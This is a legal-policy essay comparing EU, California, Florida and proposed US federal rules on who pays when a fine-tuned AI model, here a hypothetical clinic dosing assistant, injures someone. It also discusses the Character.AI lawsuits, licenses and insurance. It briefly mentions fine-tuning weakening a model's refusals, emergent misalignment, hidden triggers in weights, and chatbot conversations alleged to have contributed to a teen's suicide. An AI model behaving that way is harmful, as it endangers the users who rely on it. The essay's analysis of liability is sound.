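A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some that the product rules don't cover. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims still depend on national law.

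#### Who counts as the manufacturer

In the clinic case, the vendor is the assistant's manufacturer. It is liable even if the defect came from the base model, because a manufacturer is responsible for the components it uses. The vendor can't reduce the patient's compensation by arguing that the nurse should have noticed the error, and a warning to check every dose doesn't make a defective product safe. The clinic isn't a manufacturer unless it put its own name on the assistant or developed its own version.

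Someone who substantially modifies another company's product and then supplies it can also become its manufacturer. Where product safety law doesn't define a substantial modification, the change has to meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

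Like Article 25 of the AI Act, this test doesn't depend on the amount of computing used, so turning a general health chatbot into a dosing tool with a new prompt could meet both conditions.

Oddly, the first condition could let a modifier use the developer's own risk assessment as a defense. If the developer predicted in it that fine-tuning would weaken refusals, the modifier could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. This defense might work for someone who only alters a finished product, but not for the vendor in the clinic case, which made the assistant.

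For a modifier to become the manufacturer, the change must also have been outside the original manufacturer's control, and authorizing a change counts as control. Open licenses explicitly allow modification. The European Parliament and Council explain that a company doesn't consent to an added component just by making the addition technically possible, but they don't discuss licenses that permit any modification. If a court treated such a license as consent, the developer could be responsible for defects that strangers introduced. That would be harsh, and no court has yet had to decide the point.

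#### What the patient has to prove

The patient has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. It also presumes a defect if the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

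If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she doesn't have to explain how the model works. The vendor can still rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a vendor that never tested its doses has no results to disclose. The vendor may have to compile a document from existing records, but the directive doesn't clearly penalize it for failing to keep records. Logging is an exception, because the court presumes a defect if the law requires a product to keep logs and it can't.

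Poor supplier records can make a company liable. Suppose the clinic bought the assistant from a reseller, and the patient can't find a responsible company in the EU. If the reseller can't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request, she can claim from the reseller. Unclear lineage also gives her more time to sue, because the three-year limit starts only when she knows, or should know, who is responsible. Her right to compensation still normally ends 10 years after the product's release.

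#### The developer of the base model

If the vendor can't pay, the patient may try to claim from the base model's developer. She has to show that the model was defective and that its defect made the assistant defective. The developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the release, or that it came from the assistant's design. A signed copy of the original files would help the developer, who could run them to show that the original model gives the right dose.

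Developers of hosted models can't use the first defense as easily, because they control their models after launch and so remain liable for defects that their own updates introduce. If OpenAI changed the model behind a medical assistant and the new version got doses wrong, OpenAI could not excuse itself by showing that the old version got them right.

All developers can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, whether or not the company had it. A vendor could hardly claim in 2027 that nobody knew fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, because Qi and colleagues published that result in 2023. The defense also varies by country, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

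Free and open-source software is exempt from the directive if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model for fun is probably not liable under it. A company that builds the hobbyist's model into a paid product is liable for the model's defects and can't use the directive to make the hobbyist reimburse it.

It is much less clear whether this exemption protects Alibaba or Meta. The directive treats a free product as commercial if a company supplies it for business reasons, and a court could decide that a free model promotes the developer's cloud service. The definition of open-source software also refers to openly shared source code and the freedom to modify and redistribute it, so an open-weight model with a restrictive license may not qualify, even if its developer earns nothing from it.

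### California's AB 316

California generally holds people responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The California Legislature passed AB 316, which added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. This section bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously.

The law has no size threshold, so it covers a hobbyist with one adapter as well as OpenAI, but it doesn't make either automatically liable. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition narrow, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

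AB 316 may not change the outcome of many cases. In a letter asking Governor Newsom to sign it, supporters at the University of San Diego (2025) wrote that the bill only clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be. They also warned that without it, injured people might have no recourse, because a company could blame the machine.

If the clinic case happened in California, the vendor couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model gave the wrong dose autonomously. The patient would still have to prove that the vendor was careless, for example because it released the assistant without testing doses after fine-tuning. If the vendor had tested the assistant on 2,000 dosing questions, corrected the errors and kept the results, it could argue that it took ordinary care. Under the EU directive, the same results might help it dispute that the assistant was defective, but care alone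 would not be a defense.

The vendor could also try to shift part of the blame to the clinic or the base model's developer. To blame the developer, the vendor would have to know which model it started from and show that the error was already in that model.

### The proposed AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed federal product liability rules for AI in the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

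The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. Its definition of design includes testing, fine-tuning and choosing training data, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. A company whose fine-tuning caused emergent misalignment would therefore have trouble arguing that it didn't design the misaligned behavior.

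A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. As in the EU, permission matters, because a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's purpose, function or design and the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. The original developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by such a modification. An open-weight developer that lets people change anything might lose this protection, because it authorized the change.

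In the clinic case, the vendor would count as a developer because it fine-tuned the model. The court would dismiss the clinic from the case if the vendor was present and could pay, unless the clinic had modified or misused the assistant. If the vendor was insolvent, the clinic could have to pay as if it were the developer. It could then try to recover the money from the vendor, but the vendor would have no money to repay it.

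This rule would make clinics more careful about whom they buy from. It could also bankrupt a small clinic that did nothing wrong. The patient's best alternative would be to sue the base model's developer, if she could identify it and show that its own design contributed to the injury.

### The Character.AI lawsuits

The best-known American case involves Character.AI, an app whose users talk to chatbots called Characters. Users customize many of these by prompt, typing a name, a description and a definition, and can share the result. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide. She also sued its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on the LaMDA chatbot model.

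In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* continue. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so the order didn't establish that anyone had done wrong. Character.AI had argued that its software wasn't a product for purposes of strict liability, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, but the court allowed the product claims. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) explains that the plaintiff blamed the app's design for making the harmful conversations possible. The court also declined, for the time being, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

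#### Google as a component maker

Under the Florida rule that the court applied, a component maker can be liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building the component into a product that became defective as a result.

Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was invented and initially built at Google. The court held that using similar technology that Google had made public would not be enough to support the claim. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the app couldn't have existed without the computing Google supplied. Together, those allegations were enough for the claim to continue.

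Google disputed this. A spokesperson quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* said Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

An open-weight developer falls between these positions. It supplies more than public research, because the finished product runs on its weights, but it usually doesn't help each vendor build the model into a product. The developer in the clinic case would therefore probably be liable under the Florida rule only if the released model was itself defective. To prove that, the patient would need to identify the exact base version, which the vendor may not have recorded.

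The court also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help, and ordinary business services don't count. Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of its models and to computing services tailored to Character.AI.

This gives companies that host or fine-tune models a reason not to audit their customers' variants. If a provider audits a variant, discovers that it is dangerous and keeps running it, the audit could be used as evidence that the provider knew of the danger. A provider that never audits is safer from this claim, because carelessness isn't enough to prove it, but could still be liable for negligence.

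#### Settlement and bankruptcy

No jury decided whether Google was a component maker. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle lawsuits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or seek to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The 2025 order is still useful to other plaintiffs, but it is an early ruling by one trial court and doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

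Courts have continued to allow claims about harmful software design. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge refused to overturn a verdict against Meta and Google over a young woman's addiction to social media. That case didn't involve AI chatbots or liability for a model someone else built.

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it couldn't find a suitable buyer. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

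Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in 2023, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). A US bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company but not against other defendants. Anyone with a new claim against Character.AI would therefore have a strong reason to look for a solvent company further up the supply chain.

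### How contracts and insurance move the loss

Companies can agree by contract who will bear a loss, but they usually can't take away the rights of an injured person who never signed it. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes the victim. After paying, the manufacturer can seek a contribution from others who are liable, as far as national law allows.

Licenses for open-weight models shift losses to downstream users. Qwen3's Apache 2.0 license supplies the model "as is" and disclaims most liability. Meta's Llama 3.1 license does the same, and also requires users to cover Meta's losses if someone else sues over their use of the model. If the patient sued Meta and won, Meta could try to recover the money from the vendor, a 12-person company.

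Hosted services offer their customers some protection against copyright claims. OpenAI's Copyright Shield, announced in 2023, promises to defend business customers against such claims, but it doesn't cover harm caused by a model giving the wrong dose of a drug. Such promises also commonly exclude claims that result from the customer's own data or modifications.

The AI LEAD Act would make such terms unenforceable if they waived a deployer's rights or unreasonably limited the developer's liability for harm. The EU instead allows a manufacturer that uses a small company's software to agree not to seek repayment from that company. The victim can still claim from either company. If a large hospital-software company built the vendor's assistant into its own product, such an agreement could keep the vendor in business after an accident.

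Insurance could ensure the patient gets paid, but the vendor may not have the right policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds one to a general liability policy can refuse to pay for injuries caused by generative AI. Reed Smith advises companies selling in the EU to check their product liability, cyber and professional policies for exclusions and gaps, and to make sure their supplier contracts entitle them to the information they would need to defend a claim. A vendor building on a downloaded model has no supplier to negotiate with, so it has to collect that information itself.

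### The clinic case under each law

The table assumes that the vendor's assistant reached the market in 2027, and that the patient lives wherever the law in question applies.

| Law | Who probably pays | Missing record that could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | The vendor, even if it was careful | The base model's name and version, if the vendor can't pay and the patient needs to claim from the developer |
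| California negligence law with AB 316 | The vendor if it was careless, and perhaps the clinic | Tests of the assistant's doses, which could show that the vendor took care |
| Florida's component rule | The developer, if its released model was defective | The exact base model, without which nobody can show that the error was there at release |
| AI LEAD Act, if Congress passed it | The vendor, or the clinic if the vendor is insolvent | Proof that the developer's own design contributed, which the clinic would need to recover money from it |

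If there is no record of which model the assistant was built on, the patient's claim suffers less in the EU than in the United States, as long as the vendor can pay. The vendor has to compensate her whichever part of the assistant was at fault. If the vendor is bankrupt, she needs much the same evidence against the developer as an American patient would, though EU courts can presume some of the facts. Member states may set up compensation funds for victims of insolvent companies, but the directive doesn't require them to.

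### Should the developer or the modifier pay?

Making the upstream developer liable puts pressure on the company that knows most about the base model. It chose the training data, and it can fix an error once so that thousands of modifiers don't each have to discover it. It is also more likely to have the money to pay damages. Without liability, it has less reason to spend money preventing faults that appear only in other companies' products.

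The main objection is that developers may stop publishing their weights. Suppose 1,000 businesses use a model, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a €2 million injury that the developer has to pay for. The expected bill is €2 million a year. A developer that sells access could cover this by charging each customer €2,000 more a year, but one that gives the model away can't, and it can't monitor or withdraw the variants either. Keeping the model private would be the simplest way to limit the bill, but hospitals that need a local model would lose a useful option.

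Supporters of upstream liability can reply that the developer should be liable only for defects in the files it released. Makers of brakes and batteries accept that responsibility even though they don't control every product that contains their parts. Most large developers also publish models for commercial reasons, so they benefit from releasing them.

This reply is convincing for a hidden trigger in the weights or a serious flaw that the developer knew about and didn't disclose, but less so for ordinary mistakes. Every general model sometimes gets a dose wrong, and it is hard to call a model defective for failing at a medical task its developer never promised it could do. A general-purpose model often has no specification to judge it against, as a brake does, only a list of benchmark scores.

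Downstream liability fits that case better. The vendor decided to use the model for dosing, and it could have tested the doses, made the assistant quote the drug guide directly, or required a pharmacist to approve each answer. The base model's developer could have done none of this, because it didn't know the assistant existed.

But liability only encourages care if the company has enough to lose. In the earlier example, €2,000 of testing would have prevented an expected €6,000 of harm. If the vendor has only €50,000 to lose, reducing the risk by two percentage points saves it an expected €1,000, which is less than the tests cost. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that companies with more than 12 employees can have this problem too.

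Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers in many countries, is probably the best answer. The insurer could pay the full €300,000 and would have good reason to demand dose tests before selling the policy. Even without a legal requirement, clinics could refuse to buy from uninsured vendors. Both approaches depend on insurers covering AI at a price small companies can afford, and the new exclusions suggest they may not. Insurers also need records of past accidents to set a price, and many accidents caused by customized models may never be traced to them.

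The argument that small modifiers can't test properly is weaker for a product with a narrow purpose. The vendor of a dosing assistant has to check that it gets doses right, not measure everything that fine-tuning might have changed, and it could use the clinic's own drug guide to write an answer key for a few thousand questions. Testing for an unexpected fault such as emergent misalignment is much harder, so the vendor has a better claim to the developer's help with that.

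A sensible division of liability would make the vendor pay first when its product fails at its advertised job. The developer would share the cost if its released model had the same fault, or if it knew of a danger and gave no warning. When evidence is missing, whoever could most easily have kept it should bear the loss. Here that is the vendor, which could have saved the weights, the prompt and the name of the base model for almost nothing, while the patient could not have saved them at all.
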